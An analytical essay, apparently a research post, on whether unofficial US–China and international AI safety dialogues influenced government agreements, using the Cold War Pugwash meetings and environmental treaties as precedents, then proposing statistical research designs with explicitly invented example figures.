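His example does not rule out that dialogues had an influence. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the July 2025 IDAIS meeting, which may have encouraged it to do more testing. Alternatively, an existing interest in safety may have led the laboratory both to develop tests and to host the scientists. Knowing when it planned and began its tests would help to show which is more likely.

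The failure in Geneva also casts some doubt on the view that Track II prepared the official talks of 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for those talks. But Ryan Hass, who helps run that dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The experts may have helped persuade their governments to meet, but more than four years of unofficial talks had not led the governments to agree on the meeting's purpose.

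### How far to trust the participants

Participants know things that documents leave out, such as who briefed whom and which objections people dropped. Edelman also points out that Track II lets governments explore ideas with "total deniability". An official who took an idea from a dialogue may be free to deny it, so official silence is weak evidence that the dialogue had no influence.

But participants see only part of the process. Shanahan knows what experts told each other and can know what his group told the Pentagon. He had left government years before the Lima statement, and nothing in his published remarks indicates that he knows why Xi agreed to it.

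They also have reasons to credit their own work, since many have given years to it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps to pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in January 2025 that the progress between Biden and Xi "came from the publication of a common glossary". But the two institutions had published the glossary only three months before Lima, when the official negotiation had already been under way for at least nine months. At the same event, Kahl said the dialogue's members were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the members agreed on, but he did not say that they had caused the endorsement. Xiao Qian said the dialogue's achievement was understanding and trust among the experts, and admitted that political tension had limited its progress.

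Officials can be biased too, and Sullivan has as much reason to credit his negotiators as Shanahan has to credit the experts. Beran is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues, so she has reason to speak well of them. But she led preparations for several Biden–Xi summits, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China Global Podcast*, and would have known where a proposal came from. Her account is more credible because it credits officials with the ideas, which is less flattering to the dialogues than crediting the experts.

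A small poll by Kimmel suggests that people involved in Track II or AI safety are more optimistic about talks than former officials are. He asked six people from the first group, and seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China, to rate twelve possible subjects for an official AI dialogue. The first group thought progress was more feasible on nearly every subject. The former officials gave only two subjects, one of them nuclear risk, a better than even chance of progress. Kimmel found most of these people through his own contacts, and he asked about future talks, not past ones. Still, if Track II participants tend to be optimistic about what talks can achieve, they may also overestimate what earlier talks achieved.

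The value of testimony as evidence can depend heavily on the choice of witness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher starts with a 20% probability that the Lima statement depended on Track II. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a participant would credit the dialogues if it did, and a 50% chance if it did not. One such testimony raises her estimate to 29%. Three would raise it to 51% if they were independent, but people who have attended the same meetings for years may just be repeating a shared story.

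A Chinese official with no ties to the dialogues would rarely discuss them in public. If there were a 20% chance that she would credit them if they had been necessary for the agreements, and a 2% chance if they had not, her crediting them would raise the estimated probability that they were necessary from 20% to 71%. Her silence would lower it only to 17%.

The Chinese officials who prepared Xi's position would be the most valuable witnesses to how the Lima statement came about, followed by the Americans who negotiated with them. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, might know whether Chinese negotiators ever mentioned the unofficial talks. Chinese experts could say whom they briefed and when. The details in these accounts would matter more than the witnesses' seniority because others could check them. For example, if a Chinese negotiator recalled that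 his ministry had dropped an objection after a particular scholar reported back from a particular meeting, researchers could check the date and ask the scholar.

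## Did the classic nuclear and environmental cases rule out a common cause?

The best-known precedents for the AI dialogues are the meetings between American and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. Open Philanthropy, which later funded the Safe AI Forum, paid for a review of the historical literature on these meetings. Holden Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarised the review for the funder and thought it made a fairly strong case that the meetings had influenced national and international politics. Environmental treaties are the other standard example of experts influencing governments. Researchers have had decades to interview witnesses to these events and read official papers, and they have good evidence that experts mattered but much less that any particular meeting did.

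### American ideas in a Soviet–American treaty

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to protect only two sites with them, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one. American experts had two arguments for limiting these defences. If one side could stop most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. Defences could also tempt a country to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would then have to stop only a damaged enemy's weaker retaliation.

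The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributed the treaty's ideas to an American epistemic community of strategists and scientists. They worked out a theory of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. Adler called the theory the "seed" of the agreement on missile defence. Some of the experts thought that wars came from clashes of national interest and others blamed the weapons themselves, but both factions wanted arms control in the short term. A community may therefore be able to influence policy with less agreement about causes than Haas's definition requires.

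Adler ended by listing ten things the community had achieved. The reading notes *Adler Emergence of Cooperation* (2008) quote the list at length. Most were things American experts could do at home, such as persuading Congress, designing ways to verify an agreement and preparing bargaining positions. Only the last is specifically about passing ideas to the Soviet Union. A meeting with Soviet scientists could have helped with that, but American experts did not need one to influence their own government.

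American officials had closer sources for these ideas than the scientists' international meetings. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists participants in an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT held around 1960. They included McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, who both became national security adviser, and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner and Kissinger also attended the international meetings. The same circle of experts therefore supplied ideas to both the American government and the dialogue, which is the pattern of a common cause. If the international meetings influenced the treaty, they probably did so through their effect on the Soviet government.

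### What the Pugwash meetings added

The main series of meetings, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Participants came as individuals, not as government representatives. The organisation and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it for many years, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

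Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, a book from 1999, made the most detailed case that Pugwash influenced Soviet policy. He used Russian archives and interviews, and concluded that international networks of activists and scientists "at times played a crucial role". Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an assessment based largely on that book, tests the argument about missile defence one claim at a time. The argument has four steps:

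| Step | Evidence for it | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists came to see missile defence as dangerous | Strong, but they did so independently of Pugwash | – |
| They convinced Soviet scientists | Strong for at least one important scientist | Some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and reflection |
| Soviet scientists told their leaders | They had the opportunity, but there is little evidence of direct appeals | American officials made the same argument to Soviet leaders |
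| Soviet leaders agreed to limits as a result | They used the scientists' argument in public and in private talks | They may have wanted an agreement and expected the technology to fail |

There is strong evidence that scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964. Later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. Because his earlier opinion is on record, his agreement in late 1964 cannot simply reflect a view he already shared with the Americans.

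When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists also had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear weapons together. Soviet scientists could read American articles, but these dealt mostly with American interests. At a meeting, an American could explain why limits on missile defence would be good for the Soviet Union, and try again months later if that failed. Rani therefore thinks the Soviet scientists probably would not have changed their minds without Pugwash, though she rates the evidence for this as weak.

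Much of the persuasion took place at smaller meetings between American and Soviet scientists, which Pugwash had made possible, rather than at a single conference. Witnesses date it differently. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, describes conversations in 1964, after which two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, helped change their government's position. But Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers* describes a later letter in which Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior colleagues in the late 1960s. Both accounts may be right if different people changed their minds at different times. The dates matter because by June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was arguing against missile defence directly to the Soviet premier.

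### What the Moscow archives contain

Evangelista worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He singled out a September 1972 report by Millionshchikov, the leader of the Soviet Pugwash group, as particularly valuable. Millionshchikov wrote that several proposals discussed at Pugwash had later "become subjects of examination at the government level" and contributed to treaties. He listed six agreements, including the ABM Treaty.

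Millionshchikov's report is an internal document by a well-placed insider, and few people have evidence as good for the AI dialogues. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*) note that he was trying to justify continued government support for his group. He wrote four months after the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, when it was an obvious success to claim. His report has much the same weakness as Ya-Qin Zhang's remark about IDAIS, although Millionshchikov named the agreements and his readers in Moscow could have checked his claims.

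Other records show that the Soviet government paid attention. Rani relates that political leaders learned of an argument within the Soviet delegation at a 1967 conference, between a leading scientist who favoured limits on missile defence and a military official who opposed them. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a Soviet–American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. These records do not show that any leader changed his position because of the idea of limiting missile defence.

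According to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, notes from a conversation while he was writing the book, Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. The gap is hard to interpret because Soviet leaders may have taken advice in private conversations that nobody wrote down, or the scientists may never have put the argument to them. Rani reasonably warns against treating the lack of records as strong evidence that no such conversations took place, but evidence that they did is still missing.

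Later historians have been cautious about Pugwash's influence. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, wrote that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and "may have" influenced policy directly, but that many relevant sources remain classified. Their special issue contains studies of Pugwash in six countries, but its reviewer, Lodovica Clavarino, observed that the contributors chose, "perhaps wisely", not to address Pugwash's impact fully.

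The historian Paul Rubinson's literature review, which Open Philanthropy paid for, is more favourable. As Karnofsky summarises it, people closely involved in negotiating the ABM Treaty and the 1963 test ban directly credited Pugwash. But an American negotiator would have had to guess why the Soviet side changed its mind.

### Other reasons for the Soviet decision

Soviet leaders had several reasons to accept limits whatever their scientists thought. Evangelista lists the cost of the arms race, a fear of nuclear war that went back to the Second World War, and rough parity between the two countries' forces. Parity made an agreement easier because neither side had to accept a permanent disadvantage. Technology also mattered, because if Soviet advisers had already concluded that missile defences would not work, the leaders would lose little by giving them up and would gain a diplomatic success.

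*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds an argument from national interest. It divides the aims of arms control into disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, and argues that successful agreements have served several of them at once. The ABM Treaty is the main example. A politician could therefore have supported the treaty to gain an advantage over the other side without accepting anything the Pugwash scientists had said about stability.

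Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders already thought the technology was hopeless and would have agreed to limits anyway, or that they still had some faith in it and the scientists' argument was crucial. This makes it hard to be confident that Pugwash was necessary, since the earlier steps must also have worked. Suppose, using invented figures, there is an 80% chance that the Soviet scientists needed the meetings to change their minds, and an 80% chance that they then got the argument across to their leaders. With a 50% chance that the leaders needed to hear it, the probability that Pugwash was necessary for the Soviet decision is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%.

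Rani is more optimistic than this and calls the case a "big win" for Track II diplomacy. One reader pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with her even odds. She told another reader that the discussions were probably necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits, but not for the treaty itself, because Soviet negotiators might have accepted the same limits if the Americans had proposed them, though she thought this unlikely.

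She also chose Pugwash because it was a plausible success, to find out how much such dialogues can achieve at their best. That is a sensible question for a funder, but we can learn little from the answer about how often dialogues succeed. Historians would be less likely to study a dialogue whose participants had equally good access to their leaders but whose proposals had no effect.

### The test ban and the fallout scare

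Organisers have also credited Pugwash with a part in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. British Pugwash (2025) says that American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 meeting developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would detect seismic activity from a distance, and that this meeting and the discussions that followed influenced the signing of the treaty.

The claim is easier to check than most because it specifies a meeting and an idea. The treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where seismic instruments are most needed to detect them, so it did not require the black boxes the scientists had invented. The black boxes may still have helped by keeping negotiations going or making a wider ban look possible, but the text of the treaty is not evidence that they did.

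There is also an obvious common cause. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was much larger than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. The crew fell ill and one man died. Kraft and colleagues describe the worldwide alarm that followed as crucial to the origins of Pugwash. The historian John Krige, another of the special issue's reviewers, notes that the US State Department's own history links the treaty's origins to public concern about fallout. The alarm could therefore have produced both the scientists' meetings and the treaty:

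Pugwash ← alarm about fallout → test ban

This would also explain why governments banned tests in the atmosphere, which spread fallout widely, but not underground tests. Pugwash may still have contributed, since its scientists compared data on fallout and may have helped governments understand the danger. If so, it was one of the ways the alarm led to the treaty. Krige suggested that historians start by looking for such an effect.

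Ideas could also have come to Pugwash from governments. Krige describes how Chinese authorities selected their delegates, told them what line to take and questioned them on their return. Soviet authorities controlled who attended from Eastern Europe. Western governments had less need to instruct their delegates. Krige thought Wiesner could be counted on to present views already under discussion in Washington, whether he came as an official or a private person. When such delegates agreed on a proposal that their governments later adopted, the agreement may have been partly a preview of official policy.

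### The ozone comparison

In the same 1992 special issue, Haas applied the comparisons he recommended, between countries and over time, in his own study of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of these gases.

Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had a strong position in the United States, including in the Environmental Protection Agency. The American government pressed for deep cuts in CFCs, while Britain and France, where such experts had less influence, held back. Haas concluded that the experts affected when governments acted and how strict the rules were. They had their greatest effect indirectly, by influencing the American government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, whose decisions then changed what other governments and companies could gain by resisting.

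Comparing countries helps rule out one kind of common cause. News about the ozone layer reached every government, so it cannot by itself explain why some acted before others. But the countries differed before the negotiations began. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and its companies had already adapted. American producers therefore had less to lose from new limits than European ones, and good reason to want their competitors to face the same restrictions. A government that already cares about the environment is also more likely to appoint environmental experts, so that concern could explain both the experts' presence and the early action.

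Looking at one country over time removes differences that stay constant, such as its political system, but brings back the effect of news. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A government that changed its position between 1984 and 1987 might have done so because of the hole, because of advice from the expert community, or because the community explained what the hole meant. Haas would rightly count the last as influence, but distinguishing it from the first requires detailed evidence about who advised whom.

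Haas and Adler both studied the influence of a whole community, not of individual meetings. If they are right, the AI safety community becomes a more credible common cause of dialogue statements and official texts. Citing their studies as precedents for IDAIS may therefore strengthen the rival explanation that the community shaped both.

### A case in which the experts did not get their way

Bernstein (1997), in *The Compromise of Liberal Environmentalism*, studied the environmental principles that governments adopted between the first United Nations conference on the environment, in Stockholm in 1972, and the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Early reports called for major changes in the lifestyles of rich countries, and some warned that growth could not continue. By 1992, governments had settled on "sustainable development", which treated environmental protection as compatible with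 economic growth and open markets. Bernstein called this compromise liberal environmentalism.

He tested whether a community of experts in scientific ecology could explain the change, and found that the explanation "fails in a crucial test". People often assume that science comes first in environmental policy, so if an epistemic community could set the general direction of policy anywhere, this should have been a likely place to see it.

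Bernstein proposed instead that a new idea succeeds when its source is seen as legitimate, when it fits the existing international order, and when powerful actors think it serves their interests. On this account, economic ideas did better than ecological ones. Here too, as with Cross's condition about existing norms, experts whose proposals already suited governments may look more influential than they were.

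Bernstein's and Haas's findings may be compatible. Haas studied limits on a small group of chemicals, where governments needed scientists to tell them what caused the damage. Bernstein studied twenty years of general principles for environmental policy, where trade and development were at stake. Experts may have much more influence on a technical rule than on a government's goals. If so, a testing threshold would be a better place to look for their influence on AI policy than a declaration that AI should benefit everyone.

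### Archives, hindsight and a single meeting

The Cold War cases have several kinds of evidence that the AI cases lack. Historians can read some internal papers from both sides, including ones that their authors never expected foreigners to see. In the missile case, they know what at least one important participant thought before and after he talked to the Americans. Nobody has published a similar record for a Chinese participant in IDAIS. Historians also have statements from former leaders. According to Karnofsky's summary, Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. This statement should be treated with some caution because Gorbachev was complimenting the man who ran Pugwash.

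Much of this took decades to emerge, and Evangelista could work in Moscow's party archives only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Britain normally releases government records after about 20 years, so drafts of the Bletchley Declaration may not become public until the 2040s. The Chinese papers on the Lima statement could take longer or never appear.

The Soviet precedent may also make the AI dialogues look more influential than they are. Evangelista points out that unofficial contacts between Soviets and Americans were rare, whereas Chinese and American contacts are much more extensive, so meetings between arms-control scientists are no longer so "special". Soviet scientists also had privileged access to their leaders, and he leaves open whether Chinese scientists do. The wider contacts make it more likely that Chinese officials would hear the same ideas without a given dialogue, and if Chinese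 scientists lack that access, a dialogue could be less likely to reach officials at all.

None of the studies of the ABM Treaty, the test ban or ozone isolates the effect of a single meeting. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025), a book by two Pugwash insiders, comes closest with its account of a small Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, during the Vietnam War. Three French scientists, three Americans, two Soviets and Rotblat came up with a formula there to stop the war from escalating. Washington and Hanoi could then exchange messages through French participants' personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, with Kissinger as a contact. McNamara, then defence secretary, later credited these contacts with laying the groundwork for an American offer that became the foundation for peace talks in Paris.

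In this case the meeting has a date and a short list of participants, and a senior official described what it led to. A general change in expert opinion would not have given the US government a personal route to Ho Chi Minh. But it might have found another intermediary, and both governments still had to decide that they wanted to talk. McNamara also became a frequent participant in Pugwash, so he was not an entirely detached witness.

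The Paris meeting mainly supplied a channel between governments. Sarah Beran describes American officials using Track II in a similar way, to explore how military talks with China might resume. To examine that case as closely, historians would need to know which meeting the officials used, who carried the ideas to Beijing and what answer came back.

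## Which research designs could separate the two explanations?

Governments may not release their drafts of recent AI agreements for decades, so for now researchers can see little more than what dialogues propose and what governments later adopt. Anthropologists, economists, statisticians and political scientists have tried to use data like these to distinguish influence from other sources of similarity. They have shown why this is difficult and when it can be done.

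### Galton's problem

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared the customs of about 350 peoples. Some peoples named parents after their children, and in some a husband lived with his wife's family. The two customs occurred together among 22 peoples, twice as many as Tylor expected by chance, so he inferred that the customs were connected.

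When Tylor presented this work, the statistician Francis Galton objected that peoples might have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from common ancestors. *Parasites and politics*, an article on comparisons between societies, describes Galton's view that customs from a common source are duplicate copies of the original. If ten of the 22 peoples descended from one group that had both customs, Tylor had counted one case ten times.

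The same mistake is easy to make with modern countries. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) simulated data on 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. When neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other on both variables, an ordinary regression found a relationship in up to 77% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%. The paper also reanalysed 12 published correlations and found that six were compatible with no relationship.

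The 28 countries and the EU negotiated the Bletchley Declaration as a single text, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to 29. Two proposals that a dialogue took from the same paper are not independent either.

Researchers can correct for such links if they can measure them. Claessens and colleagues got their best results from models that accounted for how close each pair of nations was in geography and language. These models eliminated the false positives that came from shared cultural ancestry, but still gave false positives 23% of the time when neighbours were very similar. For AI policy, the relevant links would include shared advisers and treaties, which are harder to measure than the distance between two capitals.

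### Manski's reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski studied the related problem of telling whether members of a group behave alike because they influence each other or because they were alike to begin with. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. The image might cause the person's movements or reflect them, or both might respond to something else. Watching for longer does not help the observer tell which is true without some knowledge of how mirrors work.

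The mathematics is in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper that he published as an article in 1993. Applied to AI policy, a simple version of his model is:

y = βm + γz

Here y is a ministry's support for a proposal, m is the average support among the ministries and experts it pays attention to, and z is the ministry's own alarm about AI. The number β measures the influence of the group, and γ measures the effect of alarm. But the group's average also depends on its members' alarm. Averaging the equation over the whole group gives m = γz̄ / (1 − β), where z̄ is the group's average alarm. If all members are equally alarmed, each one's support is:

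y = γz / (1 − β)

Suppose alarm is 1 everywhere and support is 60%. Alarm might produce all the support, with nobody influencing anybody (β = 0 and γ = 0.6). Or alarm might produce half of it and the group's influence the other half (β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6). Both cases would produce identical data, however many ministries the researcher studied.

The researcher also has to know whom each ministry pays attention to, and Manski showed that she cannot work this out from behaviour alone. If she assumes that officials follow a dialogue when they actually follow their counterparts in another government, she may not be able to detect the mistake from the data.

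A dialogue statement that comes out before a law does not by itself show that the dialogue caused the law. Manski pointed out that a researcher can use the order of events only if she knows how long influence takes. Officials might act on a statement within a week or after five years, and studies of social influence seldom had evidence for the delay they assumed.

Researchers can sometimes infer influence, and *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) states that the prospects are better when the characteristics that define groups are "moderately related" to those that directly affect behaviour. A researcher would therefore want some calm ministries in mostly alarmed groups and some alarmed ministries in mostly calm ones. If equally calm ministries supported red lines more when the others in their group were alarmed, that would suggest influence. Lecture slides from the University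 of Chicago (2021) add that, in Manski's linear model, such a pattern shows that some social effect exists but not whether it comes from the others' behaviour or their characteristics. If something hidden, such as a shared adviser, affected the whole group, the pattern would not establish that any social effect exists.

Cohen-Cole (2004) argued that the reflection problem disappears in a more general model in which people respond to several groups. Officials probably respond to several groups, including colleagues, rival governments and scientists, but the researcher would still need to know which ones matter.

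Manski concluded that data on behaviour alone were too weak, and that experiments and people's own statements about their reasons must remain important sources of evidence. Participants' testimony about AI dialogues is therefore worth collecting despite its biases.

### Why friends behave alike

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) lists several reasons why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. They may have become friends because both love thrills, an example of *homophily*, the tendency to befriend similar people. The bridge may also be collapsing under both of them.

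Shalizi and Thomas proved that when friends share an unmeasured trait, observation alone cannot in general separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Suppose Ian's friend Joey jumps off a bridge. The jump is evidence that Joey loves thrills and, since friends tend to be alike, that Ian does too. Loving thrills makes Ian more likely to jump, so Joey's jump predicts Ian's even if Ian never heard about it. Controlling for Ian's own past jumps does not solve the problem.

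A scientist who signs a dialogue statement and an official who attends a briefing on it may have met because both were already worried about AI. The scientist's signature would then predict the official's later proposals even if the briefing had no effect.

Official texts could echo scientists more than scientists echo official texts even if neither influenced the other, so this asymmetry would not by itself show that the scientists were the source. Earlier researchers had inferred influence from a similar asymmetry in friendships that only one of the two people acknowledged. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody and still found that pattern.

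They also wrote that a researcher can separate the two explanations by measuring either the traits that affect behaviour or those that bring people together. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that this usually takes very rich and expensive data. In its example, two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and both then gain weight. A survey that did not ask about injuries could make the weight gain look contagious.

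Dialogue organisers can help because they know why they invited each official. If they recorded their reasons before the meeting, researchers could compare guests with officials who had similar interests but received no invitation. Researchers would also need to know why some invitees declined.

### Governments that learn separately

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model in which governments choose policies without knowing at first how well they will work. In one, governments learn only from their own experience. In the other, they also learn from each other. The two versions are similar enough that much of the accepted evidence of policies spreading between governments could have come from governments acting independently.

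Suppose two governments ask AI companies to test their models voluntarily. Each finds that some companies skip the tests, and each makes testing compulsory a year later. If scientists from both countries held a dialogue during that year, it might seem that one government learned from the other through the dialogue.

Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call this *spurious diffusion*. They point out that the explanation assumes the problem has a natural solution, because otherwise many governments would be unlikely to find the same one independently. Compulsory testing is a fairly obvious answer to skipped tests, but if policies shared an unusual numerical threshold, the match would be harder to explain without contact or a common source.

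Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, simulated 49 states that repeatedly chose between two policies, looking for a pattern that only governments learning from each other would produce. The results supported the warning that clusters of states with the same policy can mislead researchers. Adam proposed looking instead for policies that a government reverses while the same parties remain in power, as when Bavaria's conservative government introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them. This test will be hard to use on AI until more rules have been in force for some years. Even then, a reversal might show that a government had learned from another country without showing that it learned through a dialogue.

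Volden and colleagues wrote that decades of study had produced only limited systematic evidence that governments learn from one another. Gilardi (2010) thought this might be "excessively gloomy", but agreed that the evidence usually could not separate learning from competition or imitation.

### What each explanation predicts

All four results concern data that researchers collect after people have chosen their own groups, friends and policies. Direct influence and diffuse convergence make different predictions about better-chosen comparisons:

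| Comparison | Direct influence predicts | Diffuse convergence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed proposals and similar unendorsed ones | Governments adopt more of the endorsed ones, or adopt them sooner | Little or no difference |
| A meeting that takes place and one that a chance event cancels | Official texts differ, or come out at different times | Similar texts at similar times |
| Governments with and without a link to the dialogue | Linked governments adopt its proposals more often or sooner | Both groups move together |
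| Forecasts that use the dialogue statement and forecasts that ignore it | The statement improves the forecasts | It adds nothing to what experts already thought |
| Drafts from before and after a briefing | The proposal enters after the briefing | It was there already, or came from elsewhere |

The clearest evidence against direct influence would be an official draft that contained the proposal before anyone from the dialogue had contact with the drafters. Diffuse convergence would be hard to defend if the proposal had been obscure before the meeting and was adopted only by governments whose officials had heard about it from participants. A smaller difference in adoption between those governments and others would suggest that both explanations were partly true.

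### A study of matched proposals

Researchers could make the first comparison in the table without access to secret papers:

1. Before a dialogue, they list the AI policy proposals in circulation, using papers, think-tank reports, company commitments and speeches.
2. They rate each proposal's prominence by counting how many separate groups supported it in the previous year.
3. After the dialogue, they pair each proposal it endorsed with an equally prominent one that it did not endorse.
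4. Two years later, people who do not know which proposals the dialogue endorsed search official texts for all of them, using a definition of adoption that the researchers fixed at the start.

The ratings must be made before the meeting, because a dialogue may influence officials by making an idea more prominent. A proposal that first appeared at the dialogue would have no good match, so the study would have to leave it out, even though its later adoption would be especially good evidence of influence.

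Suppose, with invented data, that governments adopt 8 of 20 endorsed proposals and 6 of 20 unendorsed ones. The gap is 40% − 30%, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is:

√(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20) = 0.15

The 95% interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −19 to +39 percentage points. The study could not separate the two explanations, because the result is compatible with no effect, a large benefit or some harm.

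By the same rough method, governments would have had to adopt 12 of the endorsed proposals for the interval to exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between adoption rates of 40% and 30%, researchers would need about 350 proposals in each group. No single dialogue produces that many, so they would have to combine proposals from many dialogues, perhaps including some on other technologies.

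Galton's problem can widen the interval further. If governments adopted or rejected proposals in packages of four, each group of 20 would contain only five independent cases. The standard error would double, and the interval would run from roughly minus 49 to plus 69 points.

### Dialogues may choose what is already feasible

Even a study with thousands of proposals could mislead, because equally prominent proposals may not be equally easy to adopt. Scientists who want results may endorse measures that governments are already prepared to accept. Suppose 15 of the 20 endorsed proposals are politically feasible, compared with 10 of the 20 unendorsed ones. Governments adopt half of the feasible proposals and a tenth of the others, and ignore the dialogue completely. On average they would adopt:

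- 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 8 endorsed proposals
- 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 6 unendorsed proposals

Feasibility alone would reproduce the invented result exactly.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction. The Beijing statement, for example, included several proposals that governments were unlikely to accept quickly. If participants in a dialogue favour difficult proposals, the dialogue could have an effect and still show no gap.

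Before the meeting, researchers could ask former officials to estimate each proposal's chance of adoption, then match proposals on those estimates as well. This would help, but matching balances only measured factors. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics to test whether people took up an online service because their contacts had. An unmeasured trait that affected both whom people befriended and whether they took up the service could still have produced part of the apparent influence.

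Drawing lots would control for feasibility better. If participants agreed on twelve proposals but had time to brief officials on only six, they could pick the six at random. Neither group would then tend to be more feasible than the other. Some scientists will dislike leaving an urgent proposal to chance. Twelve proposals are also too few to settle the question, so several dialogues would need to use the same procedure.

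Both designs estimate the effect of endorsing or presenting a proposal, which is narrower than the effect of holding the dialogue. A meeting that made ministers take AI risks more seriously might help endorsed and unendorsed proposals equally. A study using either design would then find no gap between them, even though the meeting had an effect.

### Meetings that chance cancels or moves

Cancelled meetings come closer to the counterfactual in the definition of direct influence. Suppose a flood forces the organisers to postpone a dialogue from March to October. If a ministry publishes a framework in June containing the proposals that participants had planned to discuss, the meeting cannot have been the source. If the June framework lacks the proposals and a revised version in December includes them, influence becomes more plausible, although anything else between June and December could also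 be responsible.

The reason for a change in the dialogue must be unrelated to policy. If a diplomatic dispute, such as the one over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, disrupted a dialogue, researchers would learn little from the disruption, because the dispute could also change what the two governments were willing to sign.

Cancelling a meeting may also not stop participants from influencing each other, since they might already have exchanged drafts and can still talk by telephone. Suitable cases are rare too, since IDAIS has held only five meetings. A researcher would have to collect cases from many series of dialogues and check whether official texts tended to follow the actual meeting dates or the planned ones.

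### Governments with no link to the dialogue

Suppose, again with invented figures, that governments whose officials attended briefings had adopted 20% of a dialogue's proposals before it met and 45% two years later. Over the same period, governments with no link to it went from 15% to 35%. The linked governments gained 25 points and the others 20, so the dialogue might explain the five-point difference.

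This calculation assumes that both groups would have gained equally without the dialogue. They might not have, because governments that already care about AI safety are more likely to send someone to a briefing. A government with no link could also copy one that has a link, which would hide some of the dialogue's influence.

Shalizi and Thomas mention a different comparison, using a relationship that involves the same similarity but cannot carry influence. For AI policy, this could be a statement by similar scientists that officials had no chance to use. The first IDAIS statement nearly qualifies, because it came out a day before the Bletchley Declaration. Researchers could measure how closely those two texts match and use the result as a rough baseline for similarity without borrowing. Later dialogue statements would have to match later official texts more closely than that to suggest influence.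 The baseline would be too high if participants had told British officials about their conclusions before the summit.

### Predictions registered in advance

People who explain an official text after reading it can choose the matches that suit them. To prevent this, supporters and sceptics could deposit dated forecasts in a public registry before the text is published. Claessens and colleagues took a similar precaution by registering their 12 correlations before testing whether any would survive.

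The cyber capability thresholds proposed in IDAIS's London statement would be a good subject for a forecasting test. A supporter could predict which governments will adopt them and by when. A sceptic would forecast the same things without the statement, using earlier papers, company commitments and news about AI incidents.

Suppose the supporter gives each of five proposals a 60% chance of adoption, the sceptic gives each 30%, and governments adopt two. A common way to score forecasts is to count adoption as 1 and rejection as 0, square the difference between each forecast and the outcome, and take the average. The lower score is better:

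- Supporter: (2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.28
- Sceptic: (2 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.3²) / 5 = 0.25

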